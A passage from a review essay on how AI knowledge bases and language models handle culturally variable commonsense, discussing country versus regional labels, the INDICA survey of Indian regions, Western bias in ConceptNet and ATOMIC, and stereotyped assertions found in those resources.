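where the sum runs over all the groups. Labelled facts supply P(F | wedding, G), the share of weddings in each group that last more than a day. They don't supply P(G | message), the probability that this particular message concerns a wedding in that group. Suppose, with invented figures, that F holds for 90% of Indian weddings and 5% of American ones. If a program thinks the two countries equally likely, it should put the chance of a long wedding at 47.5% and probably ask. If a mention of Chennai makes India 95% likely, the chance rises to about 86%. A program that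 silently assumes an American wedding will answer 5% in both cases.

Now suppose that three people ask an assistant how much time to take off work for a wedding:

- A woman in Chennai has an invitation from a neighbour. The assistant should allow several days, and needn't explain why.
- A man in Ohio has an invitation to a wedding in Chennai. He also needs several days, but the assistant should tell him so, because he may be expecting an afternoon.
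- A woman in Chennai has an invitation to a wedding in Ohio. The assistant should tell her that the event itself will probably take only part of a day.

To answer well, the assistant has to know the facts about weddings, which determine how much time each person needs, and what that person already assumes, which determines what it has to explain. An assistant with only one group's defaults would give the first woman the wrong answer. If it had labelled facts but didn't know what people assume, it might lecture her about Indian weddings or fail to warn the man in Ohio.

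A defender could answer that defaults are facts too, since "people in Chennai expect weddings to last several days" is true for everyone. That is correct, so one store could hold everything a system needs, but only if every assertion about a custom has a label saying whose custom it is. If a builder adds "Indian weddings last several days" and leaves "weddings last a few hours" unlabelled, a program that looks up "wedding" will still find the American custom and treat India as an exception to it.

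In *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024) name the group in every assertion, as in (tipping; Japan; not a common practice). They had a language model write contrasting pairs of assertions, so that the United States is labelled as well.

### Do systems misread people?

Bhatia and Shwartz illustrate the danger with the sentence "PersonX eats a dutch baby". COMET predicted that PersonX would want to throw up or wash the baby, because it failed to identify a "dutch baby" as a pancake. The example is weak, since the Dutch baby is an American dish with German roots, and the error shows a gap in vocabulary more than a Western point of view.

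Their test with film images is better evidence. They took a model that answers questions about scenes from films and added inferences from either COMET or their own version of it, trained on cultural assertions. On 328 images from four regions, COMET raised accuracy from 58.6% to 59.6%. Results improved a little for Western and East Asian images and got slightly worse for African and South Asian ones. The culturally trained version reached 63.5%. But its gain over the original model was larger for Western images (4.7 points) than for South Asian ones (3.3 points), so cultural knowledge may not explain the whole improvement.

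Language models that don't consult a knowledge base have related problems. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared four leading models with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The models severely underestimated how much societies differ. For many scenarios, they were also poor at identifying which societies found the behaviour more acceptable, though they did better on kissing and flirting.

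Even a model that has the right facts may not use them. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested this with units of measurement, which have a standard answer in most countries. The researchers wrote conversations with hints about where the user lived, such as a French shop or phone number, in which the user then asked for something like the temperature in a picture. Models named the right country about 80% of the time with one hint and almost always with two, but their choice of units improved much more slowly. When the models were told to work out the user's background before answering, most of the gap disappeared for the larger ones, though smaller ones still struggled. The study tested mainly small or inexpensive models, so the strongest systems may do better. Still, it shows that a model can have a fact about a group without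 using it as a default.

Written assertions may help to close this gap. Nguyen and colleagues gave dialogue systems relevant cultural assertions that GPT-3.5 had generated, and human judges found the replies more specific and more culturally sensitive. The models already had much of this knowledge, so the benefit probably came in part from supplying the right fact when it was needed. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that developers can control which assertions a system uses.

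Madhusudan and colleagues also argue that the usual remedy of training on more data may not help when people disagree because their customs differ. More text does help a model learn rare facts that hold everywhere, such as unusual properties of objects. A larger sample of weddings from around the world gives a more exact average, but the woman in Chennai and the man in Ohio are not asking about an average wedding. More data can help if the text also indicates whose wedding it describes and the model learns to take that into account. The results on units suggest that models already pick up such clues well but are worse at using them.

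## The case against treating countries as cultures

Adding "in India" to an assertion limits it to one country but still presents it as true throughout that country, which, as Madhusudan and colleagues point out, has 28 states and 22 official languages. Critics of country labels say that this replaces a single supposedly uniform culture with a couple of hundred smaller ones. They agree with Acharya and colleagues that much everyday knowledge depends on culture. But a nation is a political unit, and what people take for granted may be shared in only part of a country or across several.

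### Stand-ins for culture

Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, read 90 papers on culture and language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. The choice of data served as the definition, so Adilazuarda and colleagues call the data "proxies of culture". Demographic proxies pick out a group of people, for example by country, language or religion. Semantic proxies are topics such as food or etiquette. A dataset about Indian festivals uses both. Region was a proxy in 37 of the papers and language in 35. Caste got little attention, which Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute to categories that follow Western debates about diversity.

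They don't reject country labels, though. They say comparing one non-Western country with "the West" is bad sociology because the West contains as many different groups as anywhere else. But the comparison is still a practical way to show that models have less information about non-Western customs.

Using languages instead of countries doesn't avoid the problem. *RegioZH* (2026) has 2,607 questions about local Chinese expressions in mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. Models did much better on expressions from some places than from others, and they sometimes recognized the local wording but still chose a meaning from another place. A dataset labelled "Chinese" would hide both the uneven performance and these errors.

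Many researchers know that their proxies are crude. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviewed the limitations that researchers acknowledged in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. Nationality was a proxy in 36% of the papers. In about 37%, researchers acknowledged a problem with their choice of proxy, and in 28% they said specifically that it was too coarse to capture differences within a group. In 12% they said that their data were static while culture changes, and in 14% they worried about collecting stereotypes as if they were knowledge. These percentages count only the faults researchers admitted, so they probably understate how common the faults are, and they don't measure how much damage the faults do.

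### Culture as something people do

Zhou and colleagues think these limitations keep coming back because the field has no theory of culture. They borrow one from sociocultural linguistics, which studies how people use language to show who they are. Sociolinguists once had a similar problem. Their early studies sorted speakers by class or gender, later ones looked for groups that mattered locally, and more recent ones treat identity as something people perform. Mary Bucholtz and Kira Hall set out the theory in five principles:

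- Emergence: people create identities by interacting, so one person can take on several cultural roles.
- Positionality: identity has many levels, from nationality down to a role in a single conversation.
- Indexicality: words, clothes and gestures point to social meanings, as an accent can point to a home town.
- Relationality: an identity gets its meaning from its relation to other identities, including contrast with them.
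- Partialness: every description of a culture is incomplete and depends partly on who is describing it.

One of their examples is an exchange between two Latina pupils from rival gangs at an American high school. Lupe asks in Spanish what Patricia is looking at. Patricia tells her not to speak Spanish to her, because her Spanish isn't good enough. Both girls treat Spanish as a sign of being Mexican, and they are fighting over who is entitled to use it. A dataset that recorded only that Mexican-American pupils speak Spanish would leave out this dispute.

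This theory explains well why labels mislead, but not what the builder of a knowledge base should write instead. Zhou and colleagues accept that current computational methods fall far short of the theory.

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, give more practical advice. They examined 20 benchmarks (standard tests for models) and found six recurring faults:

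- drawing on websites whose users are mostly Western and urban
- treating countries as cultures
- letting a few annotators stand for a whole group
- reducing moral judgements to survey scales
- assuming that members of a culture agree
- removing the context from a situation

One test, SeaExam, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. But by the researchers' own checklist, only six benchmarks treat countries as cultures, while 16 rely on a few annotators to represent everybody. Dividing countries into smaller units would not fix this more common fault.

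AlKhamissi and colleagues would have social scientists help lead a project from the first question to the final evaluation. Members of the community would help write the scenarios. Annotators could explain their answers and disagree, and the dataset would keep several accepted answers instead of a majority vote. Nationality would remain as "one layer among many". The proposal follows the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who wanted "thick" descriptions that include what people think they are doing and why. "Indian families mourn for 13 days" is a thin description. A thick one might add what a particular family believes the thirteenth day is for, and which relatives can stay away. A triple can't hold that detail, so a knowledge base built this way would have to store people's accounts alongside the assertions. AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't test whether models do better with such data.

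### Five regions of India

Madhusudan and colleagues built a dataset, INDICA, to measure how much everyday knowledge varies within one country. They picked eight areas of daily life from a classification that anthropologists use, and wrote 611 questions with help from GPT-4. They then recruited 25 people online, five each from the north, south, east, west and centre of India. Every participant had spent most of their life in their region, and answered all 611 questions in their own words.

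The researchers recorded an answer to a question for a region only if at least four of its five participants gave equivalent replies. They kept the 515 questions for which at least one region met this standard. The west had an answer to 68.7% of these questions, and the east to only 53.6%. The next table gives some of the results.

| Question | North | South | East | West | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
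| Most common gift for new parents | jewellery | bangles | clothes | clothes | jewellery and sweets |
| Main season for discounts | Diwali | Diwali and Pongal | Durga Puja | Diwali | Diwali |
| Auspicious fabric for celebrations | silk | silk and cotton | no consensus | silk | silk |
| Are tinted car windows allowed? | no | no | no | no | no |

All five regions had an answer to 132 of the 515 questions, and they gave the same answer to 52 of these, or 39.4%, which is the study's best-known figure. The 52 questions are only about 10% of the full 515, but most of the other 90% are questions that at least one region had no answer to, rather than questions the regions disagreed on.

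The figure also depends on a strict rule for agreement. "Silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers, and so did "jewellery" and "bangles", although bangles are jewellery. GPT-4o made a first pass with instructions to count two regions as agreeing if any part of their answers matched. It found agreement in 87.9% of the comparisons between pairs of regions. When the researchers applied the strict rule by hand, agreement fell to 59.1%. Some of that drop may come from correcting GPT-4o's mistakes, but 39.4% clearly understates how much the regions overlapped.

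With five people per region, the strict rule can even produce differences where none exist. Suppose that everyone in India would mention silk, and that 70% of people in every region would also mention cotton. Cotton becomes part of a region's answer if at least four of the five participants mention it, which has a probability of

5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.53.

The five regions match exactly only if all of them include cotton or none does. The probability of that is 0.53⁵ + 0.47⁵, or about 6%. So the regions would usually appear to disagree even though their customs were identical.

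However, chance can't explain the clearest differences. If 80% of people everywhere would say "Diwali", the probability that four out of five people in one region would name a different festival is below 1%. The pattern across topics also makes sense, since all five regions gave the same answer to 12 of the 53 questions about traffic but to only 2 of the 109 about festivals and rituals.

INDICA is therefore good evidence that some Indian customs are regional, but weaker evidence for the researchers' broader conclusion that cultural commonsense is regional and not national. They surveyed only India, so they can't tell whether two Indian regions differ as much as two countries, such as India and Thailand. They also included the words "in your region" in every question, which may have encouraged people to think of what makes their region special.

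### Testing models on INDICA

Madhusudan and colleagues then put the questions to eight language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first test, each question named a region, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the replies with the participants' answers. Depending on the model, 13.4% to 20.9% of replies were fully correct. With half a mark for partly correct replies, the scores rose to about 50%.

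These results sound worse than they are. Only 11% to 18% of the replies were wrong. The rest were partly correct, and the judge was told to give that mark to any reply that added something to the participants' answer, even something true. Of 100 partly correct replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the researchers examined, 89 included too much and only one included too little. Some of the extra material was doubtful, though. Asked what ornaments men in central India wear every day, one model correctly listed rings but added a thread in the style of a mangalsutra, a necklace for married women. Since true and false additions earned the same half mark, the test can't measure the models' knowledge of each region.

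The second test left out the region to see which customs the models treat as typical of India. It used 79 questions to which the regions had given at least three different answers. The models chose among these answers, which were not labeled by region. If they had chosen at random, each region would have received about 20% of the choices. Central India got 24.7% to 28.8% and the north 22.4% to 26.1%, while the west and east mostly got less than the share expected by chance.

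This lean is plausible but not firmly established. The researchers asked each question 30 times and treated every reply as separate evidence. If a model always gave the same reply, the repeats would add no information, and the largest test statistic would fall from 209 to about 7, below the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. All eight models leaned the same way, which makes a fluke less likely, although they probably learned from much of the same text. An equal share for each region may also be the wrong target for a question about India as a whole, because regions differ in population. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the models favour the north and centre because Hindi dominates Indian text online and Bollywood dominates the country's image abroad.

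### From a group to a person

A label describes a group, however small the region, but a program usually deals with one person. A statement true of many members easily becomes an expectation about each of them. Suppose a knowledge base holds ten customs, each of which 80% of people in a region follow. If the customs are independent, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of people follow all ten. Real customs tend to go together, so the true share would be higher, but a program that assumed all ten would still be wrong about something for most users. It would be wrong most often about people who already differ from their neighbours, such as religious minorities.

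Research on values shows how little nationality can reveal about a person. Much of it uses the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who scored countries on traits such as individualism. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that used his framework. About 20% of the variation in values was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the country with the higher average will outscore a random person from the other country about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) cites Hofstede's own calculation that nationality accounted for just 4.2% of the variation between individuals.

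Customs may follow borders more closely than values do. For example, nearly everyone in a country drives on the same side of the road. So the 80% figure is a reason not to infer a person's opinions from their nationality, but country labels may still be useful for everyday practices.

Zhou and colleagues make a different argument about stereotypes. They conclude that projects that collect cultural facts from the web, such as the one by Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, can learn only stereotypes. Many people in the American Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop". Other Americans know this, and the belief that Midwesterners say "pop" has itself become part of American culture. A program that searches the web for sentences about Midwesterners will find this belief rather than the habit itself. Such beliefs can persist after the facts change. People still associate Pittsburgh with the manners of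 its old industrial working class, although many of its residents now work in hospitals and universities.

That is a serious problem for anyone collecting commonsense knowledge, because sentences about a group will mostly describe what someone found unusual. The objection applies less to surveys that ask people about their own lives. It partly applies to INDICA, whose participants described their region as well as themselves.

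### What national averages are good for

Defenders of country labels reply that national differences are real even though individuals vary. In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue that culture is by definition collective, so variation between individuals is irrelevant. When they averaged answers to the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, by town or region, most of the remaining variation was between nations. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explained very little beyond what nationality did. Van Pinxteren describes a similar result from Michael Minkov and Hofstede, who used a program to group regions by their answers alone. In sub-Saharan Africa, where colonial powers drew many of the borders, the program still grouped 58 of 64 regions with others from the same country.

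These findings and those of Taras and colleagues can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose that country accounts for 20% of the variation between individuals, and that regions within a country don't differ. If a researcher averages 100 people in each region, most of their individual differences cancel out, and the remaining 80% shrinks to 0.8% of the original total. Country then accounts for 20/20.8, or 96%, of the variation between regional averages. Averages are the right evidence for comparing populations, but they remove most of the individual variation that an assistant faces when advising one person.

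More recent work also finds differences between countries. Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, trained programs to tell from survey answers which country a person came from. They used the results to measure the distance between countries, and the distances from the United States and China matched those of earlier research. Obradovich, Özak and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding the measurement of culture with a sample of two billion humans*, compared countries by the interests that Facebook records for advertisers. Germany came out next to Austria, and India next to Bangladesh. Puerto Rico, a US territory, was closer to Latin America than to the United States. These groupings are sensible, but they start from national averages, so they can't show that the nation is the best unit for comparing cultures.

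A country can have a distinct average without having a typical citizen. INSEAD Knowledge's *Five Archetypes Define National Culture* describes a study that sorted people in 60 countries into five types by their values. In 44 of those countries, no type made up a majority.

Another defence is that the available data are mostly organised by country. Obradovich and colleagues point out that representative surveys of smaller areas are very expensive. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) cites a review of 105 cultural benchmarks that found them concentrated on national categories and majority groups. The available data are a reason to start with countries, but finer data may be scarce because researchers usually start there.

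A small survey can be affordable. INDICA's participants earned $8 an hour and each filled in 41 forms, which took 20 to 67 minutes each, so wages came to between about $110 and $370 per person. At that rate, paying five people from each of India's 36 states and territories would cost roughly $20,000 to $66,000. Finding the participants might be harder than paying them, and Madhusudan and colleagues mention both recruitment and budget among their reasons for stopping at five regions.

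### Where to stop dividing

The hardest objection for the critics to answer is that their argument has no obvious stopping point. If India is too big to be one culture, so is South India, which includes speakers of Tamil, Malayalam, Kannada and Telugu. Madhusudan and colleagues admit this, and add that customs may also vary by religion, caste and gender, and between town and country. Taras and colleagues noticed the same difficulty in older research, where scholars who split Switzerland or Canada into language regions often then treated everyone in each region as alike.

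The number of groups also grows quickly as attributes are added. Five regions, six religions, three generations and an urban-rural split make 180 combinations (5 × 6 × 3 × 2). Dividing further would eventually make each person a separate culture. Taras and colleagues rule that out because values count as culture only if a group shares them, and anything narrower is personality. But there are still many possible groups between a nation and a single person.

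Zhou and colleagues would draw cultural boundaries according to a system's purpose. They compare the task to localization, the work of adapting software for particular markets. A company picks an audience for its website rather than translating it into every dialect, and everyone can see which audience it picked. The useful boundary may not be geographical. For a medical chatbot, they suggest, how much patients know about medicine could matter more than their nationality. This approach works well for a product with a known audience, but it helps less with a general assistant or with a knowledge base that other people will use for purposes its builders never considered.

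Builders could also choose how specific a label to give each assertion, using a finer one only where it changes the answer. INDICA records which regions agree on each question, so a builder could store one rule about tinted windows for all of India and separate regional entries for harvest festivals.

This approach has a natural limit, because each division leaves fewer people in every group. Suppose that a survey has 500 participants and that half of them follow some custom. The standard error of a share p in a group of n people is

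√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is about 2 percentage points for the whole sample. If the builder splits the sample into five groups of 100, it rises to 5 points for each group, and with 100 groups of five it is 22 points. Once the differences between groups are no larger than these errors, dividing further adds mostly noise. So the regress does stop, but it stops where the data run out, which may be well before the real differences do.

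Researchers could also stop looking for one correct set of groups. AlKhamissi and colleagues propose recording national, local and diaspora ties side by side, and Cyc's builders had already allowed for overlapping subcultures. Bagheri Nezhad wants every benchmark to report who wrote its questions, in which variety of a language, and whether minorities took part. Such a record lets later users regroup the data as they need, though it doesn't establish how widespread a custom is.

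When more than one regional label fits a person, a program must work out which one applies. A family from Kolkata, in the east, might now live in Mumbai, in the west. According to INDICA's answers, the shops near them will hold their sales at Diwali, but the family's biggest festival may still be Durga Puja, so neither "east" nor "west" is right for them in every situation. A knowledge base builder would need to record that shop discounts depend on where people live, while festivals at home depend more on where the family comes from and what it believes.

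## Whose knowledge the existing resources hold

ATOMIC's triples don't show who wrote them, so anyone who wanted to add even a country label to its existing assertions would have to start by asking new people. Critics are still fairly sure that the knowledge is mostly Western. Acharya and colleagues call the usual framework "likely Western-biased", and Madhusudan and colleagues write that ConceptNet, ATOMIC and the tests based on them reflect annotators from mostly Western backgrounds. Neither paper measures this in the resources themselves.

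The criticism combines three faults that need different evidence:

- Missing cultures: a resource has nothing on what some groups take for granted.
- Local facts stated as general: a resource presents one group's habit as everybody's.
- Hostile generalisations: a resource stores an insult or prejudice about a group as a fact about it.

### What is known about the contributors

Much of ConceptNet's everyday knowledge came from the Open Mind volunteers. Singh reports how many there were and that they wrote in English, but not where they lived. Requiring English excluded most of the world's population, but it doesn't show that the volunteers were American. The later version that Speer and colleagues describe has 8 million terms, of which only about 1.5 million are English. But most of the rest are dictionary vocabulary, which reveals little about how people live.

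Sap and colleagues don't state the nationality of ATOMIC's annotators. The only clue is a footnote that compares their pay of over $12 an hour with the "federal minimum rate". This suggests that the researchers had American workers in mind, but it doesn't show how many annotators were American. Mechanical Turk also has many workers in India, and Sap and colleagues don't say whether they restricted each task to workers in one country, as Acharya and colleagues did. Hwang and colleagues describe the 173 workers who rated ATOMIC 2020 by their performance on a qualifying test, not by nationality. So the proportion of Western annotators is unknown for both resources.

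The researchers' own examples also reflect cultural assumptions. One rule in Singh's small program for reasoning with everyday sentences expands "president" to either the president of the United States or the president of a corporation. Another concludes from "Bob drove" that Bob drove a car and owns it, which is a poor guess in places where many drivers work for somebody else. Palta and Rudinger point to an even older case, the "restaurant script" that Roger Schank and Robert Abelson published in 1975. Schank and Abelson wrote this list of what normally happens during a restaurant meal without crowd annotators, and they included leaving a tip, which isn't customary in many countries.

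### How a local habit becomes a general assertion

ATOMIC's choice of events already favoured what English speakers write about. Sap and colleagues took events from English text, and from Google Ngrams they used only the 10,000 most frequent. An event kept its details only if the words occurred together often enough (the threshold was 5 for stories and 100 for blogs). Steffensen's Indian reader expected a bride and groom to go round the fire seven times, but ATOMIC's annotators would have been asked about this only if it appeared often enough in English text.

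For the events that remain, the answers are a mixture of what different groups would say:

p(answer | event) = Σ w(c) × p(answer | event, c).

The sum runs over cultures c, and w(c) is the share of annotators who belong to each culture, not the share of the world's population. In an invented example, 80% of annotators live in countries where people dial 911 for the police. Half of these annotators mention 911 when asked what someone must do before calling the police, and no other annotators do, so 40% of all answers mention it. If only 10% of the world's people live in such countries, 5% of answers from a globally representative sample would mention it.

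The word "typically" in ATOMIC's questions hides this weighting, because annotators had to decide for themselves where PersonX lived. Acharya and colleagues asked people to answer for their own group, with questions about a typical wedding "in your society". This helps only if the researchers also record which society each person had in mind.

Small samples of annotators make cultural gaps worse. If, for illustration, 10% of annotators come from some culture, the chance that three drawn independently include none of them is 0.9³, or about 73%. Members of that culture would still answer questions about roughly 6,600 of ATOMIC's 24,313 events, but for nearly three quarters of the events, no annotator from the culture would be there to report that their group does things differently.

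A triple omits the information a reader would need to undo the weighting, because it has a place for an event, a relation and an answer, but none for c. ConceptNet's HasContext relation can mark a word as British, for instance, but that describes where people use the word, not where a habit is normal.

Checking by similar people can't restore what is missing. Before rating assertions for Hwang and colleagues, workers had to judge six examples acceptably, or get five right and give a reasonable written defence of their other answer. This is a sensible way to exclude careless workers, but it also favours people who share the researchers' sense of what is normal. Three workers then rated each assertion, and the majority decided. If workers accepted the customs they knew and rejected the rest, a custom known to 80% of them would pass about 90% of the time, and one known to 10% would pass about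 3% of the time.

Judges could decline to rate anything unfamiliar, but only 1.5% of the sampled ATOMIC assertions were left without a judgement. The rate could be this low because nearly everything in ATOMIC is universal, or because the writers and judges had similar backgrounds.

A model trained on the triples can narrow the range further. COMET learns roughly how probable each answer is, but a program that uses only the most likely answer discards the rest. If 40% of annotators mention 911 and no other answer is as common, the program will get 911 every time.

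### The number for the police

Sap and colleagues list eight ATOMIC inferences for "PersonX calls the police", including that PersonX "needs to dial 911". That is right in the United States and Canada, but someone in Britain would dial 999 and someone in Germany 110. The assertion is therefore evidence of an American or North American viewpoint, not a Western one. A more general assertion, such as "needs to dial the emergency number", would have been true almost everywhere.

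Most of the other seven hold in more places. People in any country might call the police to report a crime, and might panic or want to explain everything. The two that describe PersonX as seen as "lawful" and "responsible" are harder to judge. Where people distrust the police, neighbours may see the caller differently, and this can vary between districts of one city as well as between countries.

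This example shows that local facts entered ATOMIC as general ones, and Hwang and colleagues later brought ATOMIC's triples into ATOMIC 2020. It can't show how common such facts are, because authors choose examples to explain a relation rather than at random. Estimating the share of local facts would require people from many countries to judge a random sample of assertions. Neither team reports such a test.

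### Food customs and the models of 2023

Palta and Rudinger looked for the same fault in language models. Their dataset, FORK, has 184 questions, each with one answer that fits the United States and one that fits somewhere else. Palta wrote them from web searches, blogs and travel guides. Some questions name a country, some only hint at one, and 31 give no location. One of these, shown on the dataset's Hugging Face page, asks who customarily takes the first bite when a group eats out. The South Korean answer is the oldest person, and the answer counted as American is anyone at random.

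The seven models tested were from the BERT family, already old by 2023 and now outdated. All seven had been trained further on CommonsenseQA, a set of test questions derived from ConceptNet. When the question gave no location, the models chose the American answer 70% of the time on average, ranging from 48% to 90%. This is weak evidence of a fault, since an English question with no location may well come from an American.

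Mistakes are harder to excuse when the question names the country. The next table shows the seven models' average accuracy on these questions, where guessing would score 50%.

| Country named in the question | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 | 74.7% |
| India | 11 | 62.3% |
| Japan | 22 | 50.6% |
| China | 25 | 36.6% |

A score well below 50% means the models tended to pick the American answer even though the question named China. The model bert-large did so for 23 of the 25 questions. But roberta-base did worse on the United States (38%) than on the other countries (64%), and the two newest models got 90% or more of the questions about India right.

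The differences are also less certain than the paper suggests. Palta and Rudinger report a statistically significant result for all seven models on the questions that name a country. But deberta-v3-large, for example, got 10 of 13 American questions right and 42 of 70 others, and a standard chi-squared test on those scores gives a p-value of about 0.25, so their test must have compared something else. Many questions are copies of one another with a different dish or city, so they don't count as independent evidence.

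Some of the answers are debatable too. In one question, a man orders sesame noodles in a restaurant and chopsticks are marked as correct, but he might be in Chicago, where a fork would also be plausible. To check the questions, Palta and Rudinger asked six colleagues, two from each of the United States, China and India. The two Indian colleagues agreed on only about 76% of their questions. They disagreed about tipping, which they said varied across the country. The two Chinese colleagues said some of the practices were true only in other parts of China.

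FORK supports the claim that several models of that period favoured American food customs, at least compared with Chinese ones. It is much weaker evidence about Western customs in general, since only six questions concern France, Germany or Italy. It also does not show that this tendency came from ConceptNet. Palta and Rudinger think the likely source is the English text, much of it American, that the models were pretrained on. Separating these two possible sources would require testing the same models with and without the training on CommonsenseQA.

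### Prejudice stored as knowledge

The best-measured fault of these resources is that they store hostile generalisations. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) searched ConceptNet for statements about 329 groups, defined by nationality, religion, gender or profession. They found over 100,000, including (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) and (church, UsedFor, brain washing). ConceptNet also contains the statement, apparently added by a volunteer, that a grandmother is capable of forwarding "numerous annoying prayer emails". The researchers also examined about 30,000 sentences from GenericsKB, a collection of general statements from public websites.

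Two programs then sorted the statements into positive, negative and neutral. One measured sentiment, meaning how pleasant the wording is, and the other measured regard, meaning how favorably a statement portrays the group. The researchers hid the group's name so that the programs' biases wouldn't affect the result. They counted both praise and insults as a problem, because both attribute a quality to every member of a group.

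By sentiment, 4.5% of the statements in ConceptNet were positive or negative, compared with 36.5% in GenericsKB. By regard, the figures were 3.4% and 38.6%. Part of the gap may come from the format, because GenericsKB's entries are full sentences, which have more room for a loaded word than ConceptNet's short triples.

These percentages measure how often the programs marked statements as prejudiced, and human raters often disagreed with them. Raters on Mechanical Turk labelled samples of the statements. When the regard program marked a ConceptNet statement as prejudiced, their labels agreed only 34% of the time. For the sentiment program, they agreed 53% of the time, but it missed about three quarters of the statements that the raters considered prejudiced. The raters also agreed only modestly with one another.

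The case of "british" shows how the method can mislead. Mehrabi and colleagues present it as an extreme example of overgeneralisation about a nationality. But the phrases behind the negative scores include "actual bodily harm" (a criminal offence), "accident and emergency" (a hospital department) and "blind man's buff" (a party game). These look like dictionary entries for British English rather than opinions about British people.

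Even so, the insults are real, and they also appeared in COMET's output. The researchers gave COMET every pairing of the 329 groups with 34 relations and kept ten answers for each, producing about 112,000 statements, including (mexican, Causes, poverty) and (muslim, Causes, terrorism). For an average group, about 37% of COMET's statements were rated positive or negative for sentiment and 22% for regard, compared with 5% and 4% in ConceptNet.

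The large apparent amplification is based on an unfair comparison. Most of ConceptNet consists of neutral links between words, whereas COMET had to generate what every group causes, desires and is capable of, whether or not a sensible answer existed. Some of the prejudice may also have come from GPT's pretraining.

Filtering helped only a little. Mehrabi and colleagues removed every statement that either program had marked as positive or negative, and trained COMET again on the rest. Human raters then judged 60.5% of its statements neutral, up from 55.8%, but the share they accepted as valid commonsense fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. Quality fell most for nationality and religion, by about ten percentage points each, and didn't change for professions.

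Hwang and colleagues were more selective in building ATOMIC 2020. They left out all of ConceptNet's RelatedTo links, including the claim about lawyers, and asked workers to remove prejudiced descriptions of people from three other relations. The claim about churches uses the UsedFor relation, which wasn't one of the three.

These filters can't find local facts stated as if they were true everywhere. "Dial 911" is neutral in tone, so a filter for insults will keep it. The insults themselves are weak evidence of whether a resource is Western, because people in many countries complain about lawyers and politicians, and ConceptNet and GenericsKB contain both praise for Christianity and hostility toward it.

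### Cultures with no contributors

Mehrabi and colleagues also counted the statements about each group. In ConceptNet, the counts ranged from zero to thousands, with an average of a little over 300 and a standard deviation of about 376. Some groups therefore get far more attention than others, but statements about a group may not come from anyone in it. ConceptNet could hold a thousand sentences about Indians without covering what guests at an Indian wedding expect.

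Translation doesn't fill such gaps either. *An Interdisciplinary Review of Commonsense Reasoning and Intent Detection* (2025) discusses X-CSQA, a multilingual set of commonsense questions, and observes that many translated questions keep the cultural assumptions of the English originals. A question about tipping, for example, would still assume familiarity with the custom after being translated into Japanese.

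The evidence that whole cultures are missing from ConceptNet and ATOMIC is thus mostly indirect. It rests on how the builders recruited people and chose events, not on a count of what is absent. In the mixture formula, a culture with no annotators has a w(c) of zero, so its answers have no weight, and collecting ten times as many answers from the same people would not change that.

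## How much everyday knowledge people share

Missing contributors do little harm if they would have given the same answers as everyone else. People in Ohio and Kerala both know that dropped objects fall, so it doesn't matter which of them entered that fact. The harm from the gaps in ConceptNet and ATOMIC therefore depends on how much everyday knowledge is shared this widely. Lenat defined commonsense by universal agreement but didn't measure how many people agreed. Two large surveys have since measured some of that agreement, one using thousands of claims with respondents in the United States and the other using a short list of behaviours with respondents in 90 societies.

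### Scoring people and claims

*How “Common” is Common Sense?*, a project page from the Computational Social Science Lab (CSSLab) at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the usual definition of common sense as circular. Common sense is what all sensible people know, but the only way to tell who is sensible is to see who has common sense. In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, Whiting and Watts (2024) tried to avoid this circularity by asking people what they believe and what they think others believe.

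The researchers collected 4,407 short claims in English. ConceptNet supplied 581, such as "A ball is round", and ATOMIC supplied 697, with ordinary names in place of PersonX and PersonY. Online participants wrote another 1,462 for the project. The remaining 1,667 came from books of aphorisms, political campaign emails and news articles.

The raters were 2,046 people on Mechanical Turk. Each read 50 claims picked at random, so a claim had about 23 raters on average. They said whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would. The second answer matters because speakers leave something out only when they expect the listener to know it already.

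A person's consensus score, C, is the share of claims on which they side with the majority. Their awareness score, A, is the share on which they correctly predict what the majority thinks. Commonsensicality combines the two:

M = √(C × A).

Someone who agrees with the majority on 40 of 50 claims and correctly predicts the majority view on 45 has C = 0.8 and A = 0.9, so M = √0.72, or about 85%. The median rater scored 79%. Answering by coin toss would give a score of about 50%.

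Claims have scores too, but consensus works differently for them. If p is the share of raters who agree with a claim, then its consensus is

c = 2 × |p − ½|,

which is 0 when raters split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. A claim that everybody rejects scores as high as one that everybody accepts. Of the 22 people who rated "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed with it and 21 thought most others would. Its consensus is 0.73 and its awareness 0.95, so its commonsensicality is √(0.73 × 0.95), or 83%.

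The median claim scored 70%, so for a typical claim, most people agreed and most knew that others agreed. For example, a claim gets this score if 81% of raters accept it and 80% of raters predict the majority view correctly.

### Which claims people agree on

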